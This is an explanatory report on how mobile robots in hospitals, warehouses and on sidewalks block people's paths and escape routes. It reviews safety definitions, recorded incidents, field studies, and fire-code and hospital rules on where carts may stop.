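# Keeping mobile robots from blocking people's way and their escape routes

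## How a robot can harm people without touching them

A delivery robot has stopped on the only curb ramp at a street crossing. It has not touched anyone, but a wheelchair user who has almost finished crossing must wait in the road, and the traffic light is about to change.

A robot can harm people by blocking their way, whether or not it touches anyone. A person may be unable to pass, or may have to wait, take a detour or face added danger to get by. Engineers who work on the safety of mobile robots have mostly studied collisions, and much of their work assumes that a robot at rest is harmless. That assumption can fail when a robot stops on a curb ramp, in a doorway or along an escape route.

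### The robots and how they move

Hospitals use mobile robots as porters. Moxi, a wheeled delivery robot, carries lab samples, linen, medication and patients' belongings in 25 US hospitals, by its maker's count, reported in CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*. Larger automated carts haul laundry, waste and meals, and they open doors and work elevators automatically. They are typically 36 inches (0.91 m) wide and can weigh more than 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) when loaded, according to *Automated Guided Vehicle Systems (AGVS)* (2020), by California's hospital building regulator, the Office of Statewide Health Planning and Development. The regulator's first listed concern about the carts is obstruction of the usable width of escape routes.

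In warehouses, similar vehicles move pallets, bins and whole shelves along aisles that may also be workers' way out. Sidewalk delivery robots are smaller wheeled boxes, about knee-high, that carry meals and parcels among pedestrians who have no part in the delivery.

The simplest mobile robots follow lines on the floor or wires under it. More capable ones sense their surroundings and choose a path. Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026), the maker's own announcement, describes hospital robots that navigate with 3D cameras and lidar, which measures distance by laser. Software uses such readings to model the robot's surroundings and predict where moving things will go. In IO+'s *A robot that 'makes' time* (2026), the head of the Dutch firm Ambyon gives the example of an opening door, which may mean that a bed is about to come through, and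 adds that other firms' robots still come to a standstill in doorways. Ambyon sells a competing product, so the remark is weak evidence of how often that happens.

Next a planner picks the movement. *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, 2009) describes a planner for a self-driving car, and the method also applies to slower machines. The planner has a fixed time to decide, because the world keeps moving while it computes. Within that time it builds a branching tree of possible motions, discards those that would hit a predicted obstacle, and keeps the one that best suits the route. It also checks that, after the first step of each motion, the vehicle could brake to a full stop without hitting anything. Stopping time is the speed divided by the deceleration. A cart moving at 1 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs one second and half a metre to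 stop. The planner then repeats the cycle with new readings.

Some robots replace some or all of the planner with a learned policy, a neural network trained on examples or by trial and error to turn sensor readings into motion commands.

A robot that works near people usually also has a protective stop, a simpler mechanism that halts it when someone comes too close, whatever its planner or policy has chosen. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a factory robot that must come to a balanced standstill when anything breaks a light curtain, when someone presses the emergency stop, or when it loses communication. After any stop, it may not move again until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged the stop by hand, because the machinery standards behind the design forbid an automatic restart. This is sensible inside a factory cell, but in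 a corridor a robot with the same restart rule would stay where it halted until somebody came to deal with it.

Robots can also stop without any fault. The planner may find no acceptable move, which is known as freezing, or the robot may be waiting its turn. Delivery robots in Pittsburgh apparently waited in the curb ramp for a chance to cross the street, according to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*.

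### Egress, clear width and trajectory

Obstruction matters most where people have to get out. Egress is the way from any occupied point in a building, through corridors and doors, to a safe place. US workplace rules, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, call this an "exit route" and require it to be continuous and unobstructed. They divide it into the exit access (such as a fifth-floor corridor), the exit itself (the fire-resistant stairway it leads to) and the exit discharge (the door at the bottom, which opens on a place of safety). Fire codes keep the older term, "means of egress", for nearly the same thing, according to Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency. A cart in a fifth-floor corridor can therefore be in someone's egress route even though it is far from the street door.

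How much room a robot cart leaves in a corridor depends on where it stands. For example, a hospital corridor might be 2.44 m (96 inches) wide and a cart 0.91 m wide. The corridor width is the minimum in California's code for areas where a hospital cares for people who cannot walk, according to *Healthcare Insights: California Building Code Corridor Requirements*, a summary by the engineering firm Coffman. The cart width is typical, according to the state regulator.

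The cart always leaves 1.53 m of floor free across the corridor. That figure is of little use to anyone who wants to get past, because the free floor may lie on both sides of the cart. Clear width is the widest single gap left for a person to pass at a given point. If the cart stands at a distance *d* from one wall, the gaps are *d* and 1.53 − *d*, and the clear width is the larger of the two:

- with the cart flush against the wall, 1.53 m
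- with the cart 0.10 m off the wall, 1.43 m
- with the cart in the middle of the corridor, about 0.77 m.

A 0.77 m gap is wide enough for someone on foot but too narrow for a hospital bed, which is roughly a metre wide.

NFPA Journal (2013), the magazine of the National Fire Protection Association, reports that the association's Life Safety Code lets wheeled equipment project into a hospital corridor only if, among other conditions, at least five feet of width remain. A 36-inch-wide cart pressed against the wall of a 96-inch corridor leaves exactly five feet, so a cart left even a hand's breadth from the wall does not meet this condition.

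How long a robot is in the way matters as much as where it is. A cart that rolls down the middle of a corridor for three seconds and one that stands there for ten minutes can occupy the same position, but they have different trajectories, meaning their positions and speeds over time. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Unknown Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) formally defines a trajectory as a time-sequence of the robot's states, determined by its starting state and the commands it carries out. For a car-like machine, a state consists of its two coordinates, its heading, its speed and the angle of its front wheels. A braking trajectory is one that ends with the robot at a halt and staying there. Knowing that a braking trajectory exists may be enough for collision, but for obstruction one also has to know where the robot stops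 and how long it stays there.

### Collision, discomfort and ordinary delay

Obstruction is easy to confuse with neighbouring troubles. Collision is the clearest case, since it requires contact and obstruction does not.

Being close to a robot can make people uncomfortable even when it is not blocking their way. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) treats safety, comfort and politeness as separate principles, and defines comfort as the absence of annoyance and stress. It illustrates comfort with two distances from research on personal space, an "intimate" one of 0.45 m and a "personal" one of 1.2 m. If a person half a metre wide walks through the middle of the 1.53 m gap beside the cart, about half a metre separates the two. This is well inside the personal distance, so the person may feel crowded even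 though the way is open. The reverse also happens. A robot that blocks a fire door at the far end of an empty ward is too far from anybody to cause discomfort, and it would score perfectly on any measure of personal space. Tuning a robot to keep its distance from people therefore does not show that it leaves them room.

Ordinary delay is harder to separate from harmful obstruction, because people often obstruct each other, for example by stopping in doorways to talk or leaving trolleys in corridors. Francis and colleagues mention two pedestrians who dodge to the same side or compete for the same doorway. These are also obstructions under the definition above, though trivial ones. A rule against every delay of a second or two would hold robots to a stricter standard than anyone applies to a nurse with a trolley.

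Such delays are trivial between people because either person can end them by saying "excuse me" or stepping aside. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, looked for this mutual adjustment in six hours of video of two kinds of cleaning robot at a large European airport. The robots were good at avoiding collisions but still disrupted people's movement. A robot would halt suddenly, the person near it would halt in response, and it was then unclear who should go first. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), for which researchers walked beside delivery robots on crowded streets, found a lopsided exchange in which pedestrians kept letting the robots pass. Neither study measured how much time people lost, and most of the losses were probably small. But both give a reason to judge a robot's delays more strictly than a person's, because a pedestrian may have no way to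 ask the robot to move, and the same robot may stop at the same door many times a week.

### The assumption that a stationary robot is safe

Roboticists had good reasons to settle on standing still as the safe condition. *Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) defines motion safety as the ability to avoid collision and shows that nobody can guarantee it absolutely among people. Suppose a planner allows for everything a person might do, given only a top speed of, say, 1.5 m/s. The area the person might occupy is then a disc whose radius grows by 1.5 m every second. After ten seconds the disc is 30 m across, larger than most rooms, and every plan that looks far enough ahead ends in a possible collision. A planner that uses probabilities instead can reduce the risk but cannot prove that no collision will happen.

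Maček and colleagues settled for a weaker guarantee, which they called "passive safety", that the robot will be at rest if a collision ever occurs. In their definition, a state is passively safe if at least one braking manoeuvre from it brings the robot to a stop without a collision. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) attribute the danger to the robot's motion, especially at high speed, and defend the weaker guarantee with the motto "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". They proved that a robot that sees only part of its surroundings can maintain this guarantee whatever the things around it do. They also point out that if every moving object maintained it, there would be no collisions.

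Stopping is a good rule for preventing collisions, since it removes the kinetic energy a robot would carry into whatever it hits, which is about 225 joules for a 450 kg cart moving at 1 m/s.

But the definition of passive safety treats all resting places alike. A cart standing in the middle of a corridor has a braking time of zero, so it satisfies the condition trivially, as it would in a doorway, on a curb ramp or across a fire exit. Bouraine and colleagues acknowledged that the straightforward way to be passively safe is to brake and stay put forever. In their simulations, they had to bias the choice of commands towards movement to keep the robot from doing this.

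Maček and colleagues recognized part of the problem. Passive safety allows a vehicle to drive onto a railway track if it would have time to stop before a train hit it, even if the train cannot stop. They therefore defined a stronger level, "passive friendly safety", which adds the other party's braking time to the robot's own. It requires that, if a collision occurs, the robot is at rest and the other party would have had time to stop. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, produced computer-checked proofs for both levels and criticized the weaker one for letting a robot "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places".

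"Unsafe places" here means places where something will unavoidably run into the robot. The stronger level, passive friendly safety, deals with the train but doesn't help the wheelchair user at the curb ramp, who can brake in time but is then left sitting in the road. Passive friendly safety concerns whether the other party can stop, whereas obstruction depends on whether they can get past. If a car then hits the wheelchair user, neither definition covers the collision, because the robot takes no part in it. Mitsch and colleagues also proved results about progress, but these show only that the robot can still reach its waypoints and get through intersections.

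Engineers of automated road vehicles have met the same problem. When such a vehicle cannot carry on, it performs a "minimal risk maneuver", which may be no more than a stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that simply stopping does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because the risk depends on the surroundings, which the vehicle has to take into account. This reasoning also applies to a hospital cart, even though it moves far more slowly than a car. A stopped cart will not run into anyone, but it may endanger a patient whose bed has to come down the same corridor.

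A robot should still stop when a person is in front of it. Stopping is often only a slight inconvenience to people. Observers for *Robots Among Us*, a community study of sidewalk delivery robots, often saw the robots stop and saw people move around them or change direction. People can do this when the pavement is wide and they are able to step off it. Whether a stopped robot is safe depends on where it stops, how long it stays there and who needs to get past.

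People who must prevent obstruction, or judge whether a robot's operator has prevented it, can start with the recorded cases and the rules for buildings, workplaces and streets. They then need a way to measure obstruction and decide which harms count against the robot. Next, they need a rule that covers the robot's whole movement. They also need to understand why a strict rule can make a robot freeze, how to enforce the rule without causing that, and what the robot should do when an alarm sounds.

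## Recorded cases of robots blocking people

Most of the known cases became public because the person affected complained online, or a passer-by filmed the scene and a reporter then asked the operator for an explanation. The records are uneven but usually detailed enough to show why the robot was in the way. Some robots waited in a bad place, and some failed to select a move. Others broke down, piled up with robots from the same fleet, or kept operating as normal in an emergency. Anyone checking a new robot for hazards can check where each of these causes could occur in their own building or street.

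### Waiting in a bad place

In October 2019 the delivery company Starship Technologies began testing about 25 robots around the University of Pittsburgh. On 21 October Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue when she found one of them standing in the curb ramp on the far side. NCDJ, a US centre for disability journalism, carries part of the account she published the next month. She wrote that the robot stayed there as the walk signal ran out, and that she was still in the street when the traffic light turned green. She reached the sidewalk by climbing the curb beside the ramp, which causes a painful jolt and can leave a wheelchair stuck halfway up.

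Ackerman described the incident on Twitter that afternoon. Less than two hours later, the university paused the tests, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*. Starship's spokesman, Henry Harris-Burland, apologized the next day. He said the robots should wait behind the curb ramp and that a mapping error at that intersection had caused the problem. By the evening, the company had watched the video from the robot's camera and issued a new statement without the apology. Harris-Burland now said that Ackerman had travelled "past the robot without stopping".

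The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident*, Ackerman agrees that she got past by moving to one side and using the sloped part of the curb. Even if her wheelchair never stopped, she had to leave the ramp and detour over the curb, so the robot still obstructed her. How close she came to moving traffic is less certain. In her Twitter thread, she warned that the robots could leave wheelchair users in moving traffic, but she did not say outright that this had happened to her.

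Two other wheelchair users had trouble with the robots that month. Alisa Grishman, founder of the advocacy group Access Mob Pittsburgh, got stuck behind one that idled in a curb ramp for three traffic-light cycles, according to Government Technology's *Access Concerns Take Robots Off Oakland Pa Sidewalks*. The Spoon, a food-technology news site, mentions what is apparently the same encounter and dates it before Ackerman's. Heather Tomko, a research coordinator at the university, came up behind a robot in the middle of the sidewalk earlier on 21 October and could not get round it. She said her only option in such a case would be to turn back and cross elsewhere. Grishman's wait is the longest recorded of the three, but the tests stopped because of Ackerman's post.

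Starship changed its map to leave more room at the intersection and reviewed other crossings on the campus. *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* (Martines, 2019) reports that the robots returned on Friday 25 October under human supervision. According to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*, the university declared the service operational the following January, after Starship adjusted the software.

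The city was already worried about wheelchair users and had made Starship meet two neighbourhood groups before it issued the permit. Starship also said it had tested its robots with disability organizations, so it is not clear that more consultation would have prevented what happened. Starship at first blamed only the spot where the robot waited to cross. The intersection needed a holding point, a place where a robot can wait without narrowing anyone's route below the required width. Ackerman doubted that one existed. "I don't see a reasonable explanation for where it's going to go," she said. If she was right, correcting the map would not have been enough, and the robot would have had to cross somewhere else.

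### Unable to settle on a move

A robot that tries to make way for people can block them if it misjudges where they are going. On Friday 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a therapist with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter home through West Hollywood when he met a Serve Robotics delivery robot. He says in Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter* that the robot kept blocking him. When he finally passed, it cut him off and stopped, so his scooter hit the back of it, and then it backed into him.

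Serve conceded that its robot had blocked Chaney, but the collision is in dispute. The Star's *A delivery robot collided with a disabled man on LA street* (2025), which carries the Los Angeles Times' story, quotes the company's explanation that a system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and yielding to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed a person close by and came to a full stop, which Serve considers its fail-safe state. The quoted statement does not mention any reversing, and some people who watched Chaney's video accused him of hitting the robot on purpose.

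On Serve's account, the robot and Chaney both moved to the same side to avoid each other, and the robot's protective stop then held it in Chaney's way. Chaney was accelerating to get round the robot at that moment, so the stop contributed to the collision. The robot might have passed separate tests of yielding and stopping. Serve said it would improve its robots' navigation, though The Star gives no details. Chaney asked the company to set up an accessibility council. Members of a City of West Hollywood board also raised the incident at a meeting, along with concerns about enforcement.

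The video study of airport cleaning robots by Brown and colleagues shows a slower version of the same problem. A couple and a mother with her child were walking across a hall towards a robot when it stopped directly in their path, and both groups stopped too. If the robot had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way by the time they arrived. After a few seconds they began to walk round it on either side, but the robot started again and turned towards the mother and child, who had to hurry to get clear. Nobody lost more than a few seconds, but someone unable to hurry would have had the robot in their way again.

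In earlier work with social media videos, Brown and others found driverless cars that also halted for no visible reason. Some seemed to wait for another vehicle and then moved off just as it did, which left both stuck for a moment. Brown and colleagues call this the "halting problem" and treat the airport robots as another example of it.

Roboticists call it deadlock when two or more agents wait for each other and none advances. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, Haben Girma, who is deafblind, describes a mild case from Mountain View, California, in 2020. She stopped and turned round on the sidewalk with her guide dog to find out how a Starship robot would react to a disabled pedestrian. The robot stopped about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there. Girma waited for it to back up, then gave up and walked round it, which she points out she could do because she has full mobility.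 A wheelchair user on a narrow sidewalk might not have got past so easily.

### Breakdowns and pile-ups

Robots also block people when they get stuck. CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* (2026) describes a 2023 complaint by Mikie Friedman, a West Hollywood resident, about a robot that had got stuck on her steep street. She could not get round it because her balance is poor, though a neighbour with good balance might have been able to step around it.

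When a robot gets stuck, a remote operator can sometimes take over and drive it, as at Starship, according to The Spoon. How long the robot blocks the way then depends on how soon somebody notices and whether its wheels still turn. Passers-by sometimes help instead. Brown and colleagues cite observations from Tallinn, where people freed delivery robots from the snow.

A robot can also get stuck because the place around it changes. At the airport, one of the cleaning robots was sweeping in front of a closed gate when a plane began to unload. It ended up behind a luggage trolley in the middle of the arriving passengers, and a cleaning supervisor had to drive it away by hand. The study's main text describes the robot as blocking the passengers' way, but according to a caption it did not block the way, although people had to walk round it. Cleaning there would have been reasonable a few minutes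 earlier. The cleaners prefer to run the robots at night, when the gates are quieter.

On Monday 31 August 2026, several robots belonging to the delivery company Coco bunched together and obstructed a Chicago sidewalk. Becca Ostien filmed them while out for a run, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). Coco apologized for the inconvenience and blamed a deployment error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station for the day, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). That article doesn't identify anyone who had to turn back or mention any change to the robots or their software.

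Checking each robot separately would not reveal this hazard, because each may be in a place that would be acceptable if it were alone. On a sidewalk 2 m wide, one robot 0.6 m wide at the edge leaves 1.4 m clear, which is enough for a wheelchair. A second robot of the same width beside it reduces this to 0.8 m, and a third leaves 0.2 m, too little for anyone to pass. The error also affected the robots together, where they were already closest to one another, so treating their positions as independent would badly understate the risk.

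### Robots among emergency crews

In spring 2026, two delivery robots, apparently Serve's, met head-on beside police, firefighters and paramedics in Hollywood. The crew was attending to a man who seemed to be in a mental-health crisis. Futurism, a technology news site, describes a bystander's video in which both robots stopped. After half a minute, one backed out. The other stayed less than a foot from the group for about three minutes and left only after the crew had wheeled the man away on a stretcher.

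Futurism does not report an explanation from the operator, any hindrance to people or any change afterwards. Judging from the video, the robots may have been in a deadlock with each other, which would explain only the first half-minute. The robot that remained may also have classified the crew as ordinary pedestrians and waited for them to clear, as it would for people talking outside a shop. When a robot meets people at an emergency, it is more useful for it to leave the way it came, which it will do only if its software can recognize the situation or a remote operator steps in.

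Other incidents in the area involved emergency vehicles. In September 2025, within days of Chaney's collision, somebody filmed a Serve robot in the path of a Los Angeles fire truck responding to a call. The Star mentions this in a single sentence and does not say how long the truck waited. In January 2026, an ambulance carrying a patient collided with a Coco robot in Hollywood. CBS News reports that nobody was hurt, but that a second ambulance had to take the patient the rest of the way. The main known effect was a delay in getting the patient to hospital, which is the kind of harm that obstruction causes. CBS News does not say how long the delay was or who was at fault.

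### What field observers have counted

Individual cases show how robots block people, but not how often. Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) made the largest systematic count, reported in *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*. They put cameras at ten places on the Northern Arizona University campus, where about 30 Starship robots were delivering meals, and recorded for five days in autumn 2021. They reviewed 187 hours of video from mealtimes and breaks between classes.

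Whenever a robot and a person crossed the same spot within about five seconds of each other, the researchers measured the post-encroachment time, which is the time between the first one leaving the spot and the other arriving. They called an interaction dangerous at 1.5 seconds or less, moderate up to three seconds and normal above that. They left out people who had approached a robot on purpose.

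The video showed 201 interactions, or about one per hour. Of the 192 that involved pedestrians or cyclists, 40 were dangerous and 66 moderate. Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, reports 60 moderate interactions and says the robots were mostly to blame. The original report does not support blaming the robots. It found that the robot reached the shared spot first in 57% of the interactions, which does not show that it was at fault. Northern Arizona University's *Got robot delivery?*, a summary for the public, describes 12 interactions with a time of zero as collisions. The original report is more careful, since a time of zero could also mean that part of a person's body was directly above the robot, which is less than two feet high.

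In the study, pedestrians swerved in 105 of their 169 interactions with robots and stopped completely in only three, so they usually had to make just a small detour. Unfortunately, the categories are pedestrians, cyclists and others, so there is no separate figure for wheelchair users, who are least able to swerve.

According to the report, the more serious conflicts clustered where paths were narrow or crossed, but the evidence is stronger for crossings than for width. The place with the most interactions was one of the widest, at 20.7 feet (6.3 m), but three other paths joined it there. The narrowest, at 6.9 feet (2.1 m), had only five interactions. The researchers' final statistical model for predicting the severity of an interaction included no features of the site. Interactions were more severe when the robot arrived first and milder when the person and robot met head-on, probably because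 they could see each other coming.

Post-encroachment time measures near-collisions, so it can miss obstruction completely. If the researchers had filmed Grishman behind the idling robot in Pittsburgh, and she had rolled onto the ramp four seconds after it drove off, the interaction would have counted as normal no matter how long she had waited. If she had given up and turned back, there would have been nothing to measure. The count of dangerous interactions is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the robots blocked someone.

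In *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) recorded how pedestrians in West Hollywood veered, stopped or changed speed around delivery robots, but made only 25 observations. In interviews, 15 people with mobility disabilities said they felt they had to compete with robots for space on the sidewalk. The interviewers had shown them a video and pictures of robots, so their answers are better evidence of what they expect than of what has happened to them. Eight robotics practitioners, interviewed separately, said that problems often arise because companies think about accessibility only after something has gone wrong.

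### Inside hospitals and warehouses

In a field test at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, a robot carried blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory, through two doors and along a narrow, busy hallway. The test's report, *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (2022), gives no count of how often the robot blocked anyone. But one of its five recommendations is that robots stay out of the way by spending as little time as possible near the elevators, keeping close to the walls and, where there is room, using separate lanes for each direction.

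The Tartu team wanted the robot to wait somewhere safe when a hallway filled up, until it cleared, but they did not solve this problem. It would have required detecting the congestion and reporting it to the software that managed the robots, which did not support such behaviour. The team also concluded that staff must be able to halt a robot and get it out of the way, which becomes harder as robots get heavier. A loaded 450 kg cart with its brakes on is much harder for a porter to push aside than an empty trolley.

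Most cases of this kind are probably never reported in the news. The sidewalk cases became known because members of the public saw them. In a warehouse the witnesses are employees, and if anyone writes the incident down, the record stays with the operator. A cart that blocks an aisle for ten minutes may appear in the fleet software only as a late delivery. Anyone who needs evidence about a particular hospital or warehouse will probably have to get it from the robots' logs and from staff.

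### Deaths, injuries and missing reports

None of these cases occurred during a building evacuation, and none of the news reports or studies links a death or injury in an evacuation to a blocking robot. This is only weak evidence that no such death or injury has occurred. Serious evacuations are rare, and a robot would have to be in the escape route at the time. To link the harm to the robot, an investigator would then have to establish where it had been standing and whether anyone had needed to get past it.

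Incidents often go unrecorded even on the street, where there are many witnesses. In April 2026 a delivery robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind in Philadelphia and scratched her. She spent about half a day on some ten phone calls to report it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). The newspaper found no federal agency that tracks such complaints. The Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested the federal road-safety agency, which replied that a sidewalk robot is not a motor vehicle and referred the matter to state and local authorities. The robot's maker, Avride, said it had no public figures on incidents or complaints. In 2019 Starship did not answer a reporter who asked how many complaints about sidewalk access it had received.

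Pennsylvania's transport department does have a reporting system, under a 2020 law, and told the newspaper that Gordon-Washington's incident was the first officially reported in the state. The three wheelchair users in Pittsburgh had described theirs more than six years earlier, before the system existed. Obstruction is also easier to overlook than contact, because someone who waits at a curb ramp and then goes home has nothing like Gordon-Washington's scratch to report.

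Unofficial counts are much higher. A Chicago resident petitioning against sidewalk robots had collected more than 1,000 entries describing incidents by May 2026. The entries come from opponents of the robots and cover every kind of complaint, so they don't measure how often robots block people. But even if nine in ten were discounted, about 100 would remain from one city, compared with one official report from all of Pennsylvania.

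## What building, workplace and street rules require

Fire codes, workplace safety law, accessibility standards and local ordinances all affect where a robot may stop, but few of them mention robots. To apply one of these rules to a robot, someone has to translate it into a requirement that an engineer can build to and an inspector can check. This is usually a width to keep free, a time by which the robot must leave, or a behaviour such as giving way. The wording of a rule often allows more than one such requirement.

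### California's notice on hospital carts

In September 2020, California's Office of Statewide Health Planning and Development issued unusually detailed rules on robots as obstructions, in Policy Intent Notice 69 (PIN 69). The state's building code has no provisions for robots that share escape routes and elevators with people, so a hospital that wants them must apply for approval of an alternative to the code's usual methods. The application must include an operating plan that addresses each clause of the notice.

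The first clause bans parking in exit corridors and in the alcoves off them. Carts may not charge or wait for their next job there, or use the corridor for anything else of "moderate/long term duration". The clause gives no time limit in minutes, so the operating plan has to set one. Most real stops fall between a ten-second pause to let a bed pass, which is surely acceptable, and a half-hour wait for a nurse to unload the cart, which is surely not.

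Another clause requires the minimum egress width in the building code to be kept clear. Read literally, it would rule out most carts. If the required width is 2.44 m and the corridor is exactly that wide, a 0.91 m cart breaks the rule even while moving. Keeping 2.44 m clear beside the cart would require a corridor 3.35 m wide. The office probably had stationary equipment in mind, since the rest of the notice deals with carts travelling along corridors, but it did not exempt moving carts. The office also tells hospitals to state the minimum clearance they will maintain along the carts' path, but does not set a figure.

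Where carts go through exit doors, the doors should come in pairs, and a cart must not obstruct more than half of the required opening width. If the opening is only as wide as the code requires, it must be at least twice as wide as the cart, or 1.82 m for a typical 0.91 m cart.

This calculation leaves open where the free half has to be. A cart in the middle of a 1.82 m opening obstructs exactly half of it but leaves two gaps of about 0.46 m, too narrow for a wheelchair or for most people to pass comfortably. The call for paired doors suggests that the office wanted one door left free for people, so an inspector should check that the free half is in one piece. On that reading, a cart that passes 0.10 m from the frame takes up 1.01 m, so the opening has to be at least 2.02 m wide.

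The cart should also confirm that its path is clear before it enters the doorway. Otherwise it might meet a bed coming the other way and stop between the doors. The check needs to cover enough floor beyond the door for the whole cart to get out of the opening. For a cart 1.5 m long, that means at least 1.5 m, plus the room people need to get past it on the far side.

Several clauses deal with fire alarms. Fire doors may delay closing for up to 10 seconds to let a cart through, or 20 seconds if the smoke detectors are closer together. A cart that reaches a closed fire door must leave a clear zone in front of it, equal to at least the required corridor width. The cart should then go to a holding room in the same smoke compartment (the part of a floor enclosed by smoke barriers). It should not be able to open a fire door where a detector has gone off, and it must not interfere when the alarm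 system recalls the elevators. The hospital must show whether carts already in an elevator will stay or leave.

These clauses affect the building as well as the software. If carts travel through four smoke compartments, each needs a holding room. Smoke detection also cuts the power to automatic doors, so a cart might reach its holding room and be unable to get in. A hospital needs separate approval to keep those doors working during an alarm.

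The parking ban and the half-door limit are mandatory, but the check for a clear path is only recommended ("should"). Once the office has approved the carts, it has no authority over how a hospital runs them. It leaves that to the state's public health department and the local fire authority, so it would not get involved if a hospital with an approved plan regularly left a cart in the corridor.

The notice appears to be unchanged since 2020. In August 2026, *Codes and Regulations*, an index kept by HCAI, the state department that includes the office, listed the notice with only its 2020 date, although many neighbouring entries had revision or cancellation dates. In the webinar *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals*, the office's chief fire and life safety officer repeated the clauses on obstruction and told hospitals to use them (Timmins, 2023). Some of the notice's building-code citations had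 changed by then, so anyone preparing an application should check the section numbers against the current code.

### Whether a robot cart is "in use"

The Life Safety Code, which federal health authorities apply to US hospitals, used to require 8 feet (2.44 m) of corridor width clear of any obstruction. The 2012 edition relaxed this to 5 feet (1.52 m) beside some wheeled equipment if the hospital has a plan to move it in an emergency, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Life safety code altered to allow limited items in healthcare corridors* (2013).

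In the column *Regulations, Codes & Standards Q&A*, fire-safety consultant Keyes says the plan must provide a proper storage area on the same floor. An empty patient room does not count, because one may not be available when the alarm sounds. The hospital must also document that it has trained staff to move the equipment.

Only three kinds of equipment qualify: medical emergency equipment, equipment for lifting and transporting patients, and carts or other equipment "in use". According to Healthcare Facilities Today, all wheeled items must be in use, but Keyes, who covers the clause in more detail, says crash carts may stand unattended. A robot that hauls laundry or meals is neither emergency equipment nor patient transport, so it qualifies only if it counts as in use.

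Keyes considers a cart in use when someone is assigned to it and is using it. Housekeeping carts usually count as in use because the housekeeper is nearby and would move the cart in an emergency. An unattended food cart does not, since nobody in particular would come for it. The hospital that wrote to him had asked about carts left for more than 30 minutes, but he bases his answer on whether a person is there and sets no time limit.

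He was not writing about robots, and his test fits a driverless cart badly. Read literally, it treats even a moving robot as not in use, because no person is using it. But the test is meant to ensure that the cart will leave when there is a fire, and a moving robot with a working link to the alarm might meet that purpose as well as a housekeeper would.

It is less clear whether a waiting robot counts as in use. A robot standing outside a ward until someone unloads it is much like the unattended food cart, except that it may be able to drive off by itself. It could reasonably count as in use only while it can drive off, and the hospital would have to prove by testing that it can. A stalled robot is not in use on either reading, since it is doing no work and cannot leave. It becomes an unattended cart as soon as it stalls, and a member of staff has to be responsible for fetching it.

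The local inspector may not accept this reading, and it may not help in older buildings. Keyes gives 48 inches (1.22 m) as the minimum clear width for existing inpatient corridors. In a corridor that narrow, a cart 0.91 m wide leaves only 0.31 m, so it blocks the corridor even while moving.

### Planned and unplanned stops

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has its own rules for robot carts in its hospitals, published in WBDG's *AGV and AMR System Design Manual* (2023). Designers should not plan any normal stop or queue where a cart would keep a fire door from closing or restrict, "in any way", traffic through doors and corridors. Almost any cart standing in a corridor restricts traffic in some way, so in practice the carts have to wait elsewhere. The manual requires separate elevator lobbies with room for them to queue. The control software must also hold back a delivery when there is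 no room for it at the destination.

But this rule covers only normal stops, and other rules in the manual make unplanned stops likely. A cart must follow a marked path to within half an inch (13 mm). It may not leave the path to get around a person, a bed or an IV pole, because it could then meet someone head-on. The hospital is responsible for keeping the path clear. If the cart stops because it has touched something, it may not restart until staff have found out what happened. Nobody may drive it remotely unless they can see it.

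Together, these collision precautions can leave a cart stopped at an IV pole until a staff member comes, and the manual doesn't limit how long it can stand there. The manual does require manual controls so that trained staff can drive the vehicle away, and the push needed to start a 650-pound (295 kg) cart rolling must not exceed 25 pounds of force.

Rules against collision can also conflict with rules against obstruction over corridor width. The manual requires 0.5 m between a vehicle and any obstruction, except at places such as doorways and elevator entrances, where the cart has to slow down. In a 2.44 m corridor, a 0.91 m wide cart that keeps 0.5 m from one wall leaves 1.03 m on the other side, less than the Life Safety Code's 1.52 m (5 feet). Meeting both requirements would take a corridor 2.93 m wide. A hospital might avoid the conflict by arguing that a moving cart is in use, which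 Keyes believes the code permits even without the clause that contains the 5-foot condition. That argument is weaker once the cart stops.

The manual's rule for fire doors is hard to reconcile with its speed limit for some doorways. When the alarm sounds, a cart less than 8 feet (2.44 m) from a fire door must either pass through or reverse until it is clear, and the door may stay open for at most 10 seconds. The speed limit is 60 feet per minute (about 0.3 m/s) at doorways that staff use often and that are too narrow for a person to fit beside the cart. At that speed, a cart that starts 2.44 m away needs 8 seconds to reach the door, and after 10 seconds it is only 0.6 m further on and still in the doorway. At such doors, only a cart that is already very close when the alarm sounds can get through in time, and the others have to reverse.

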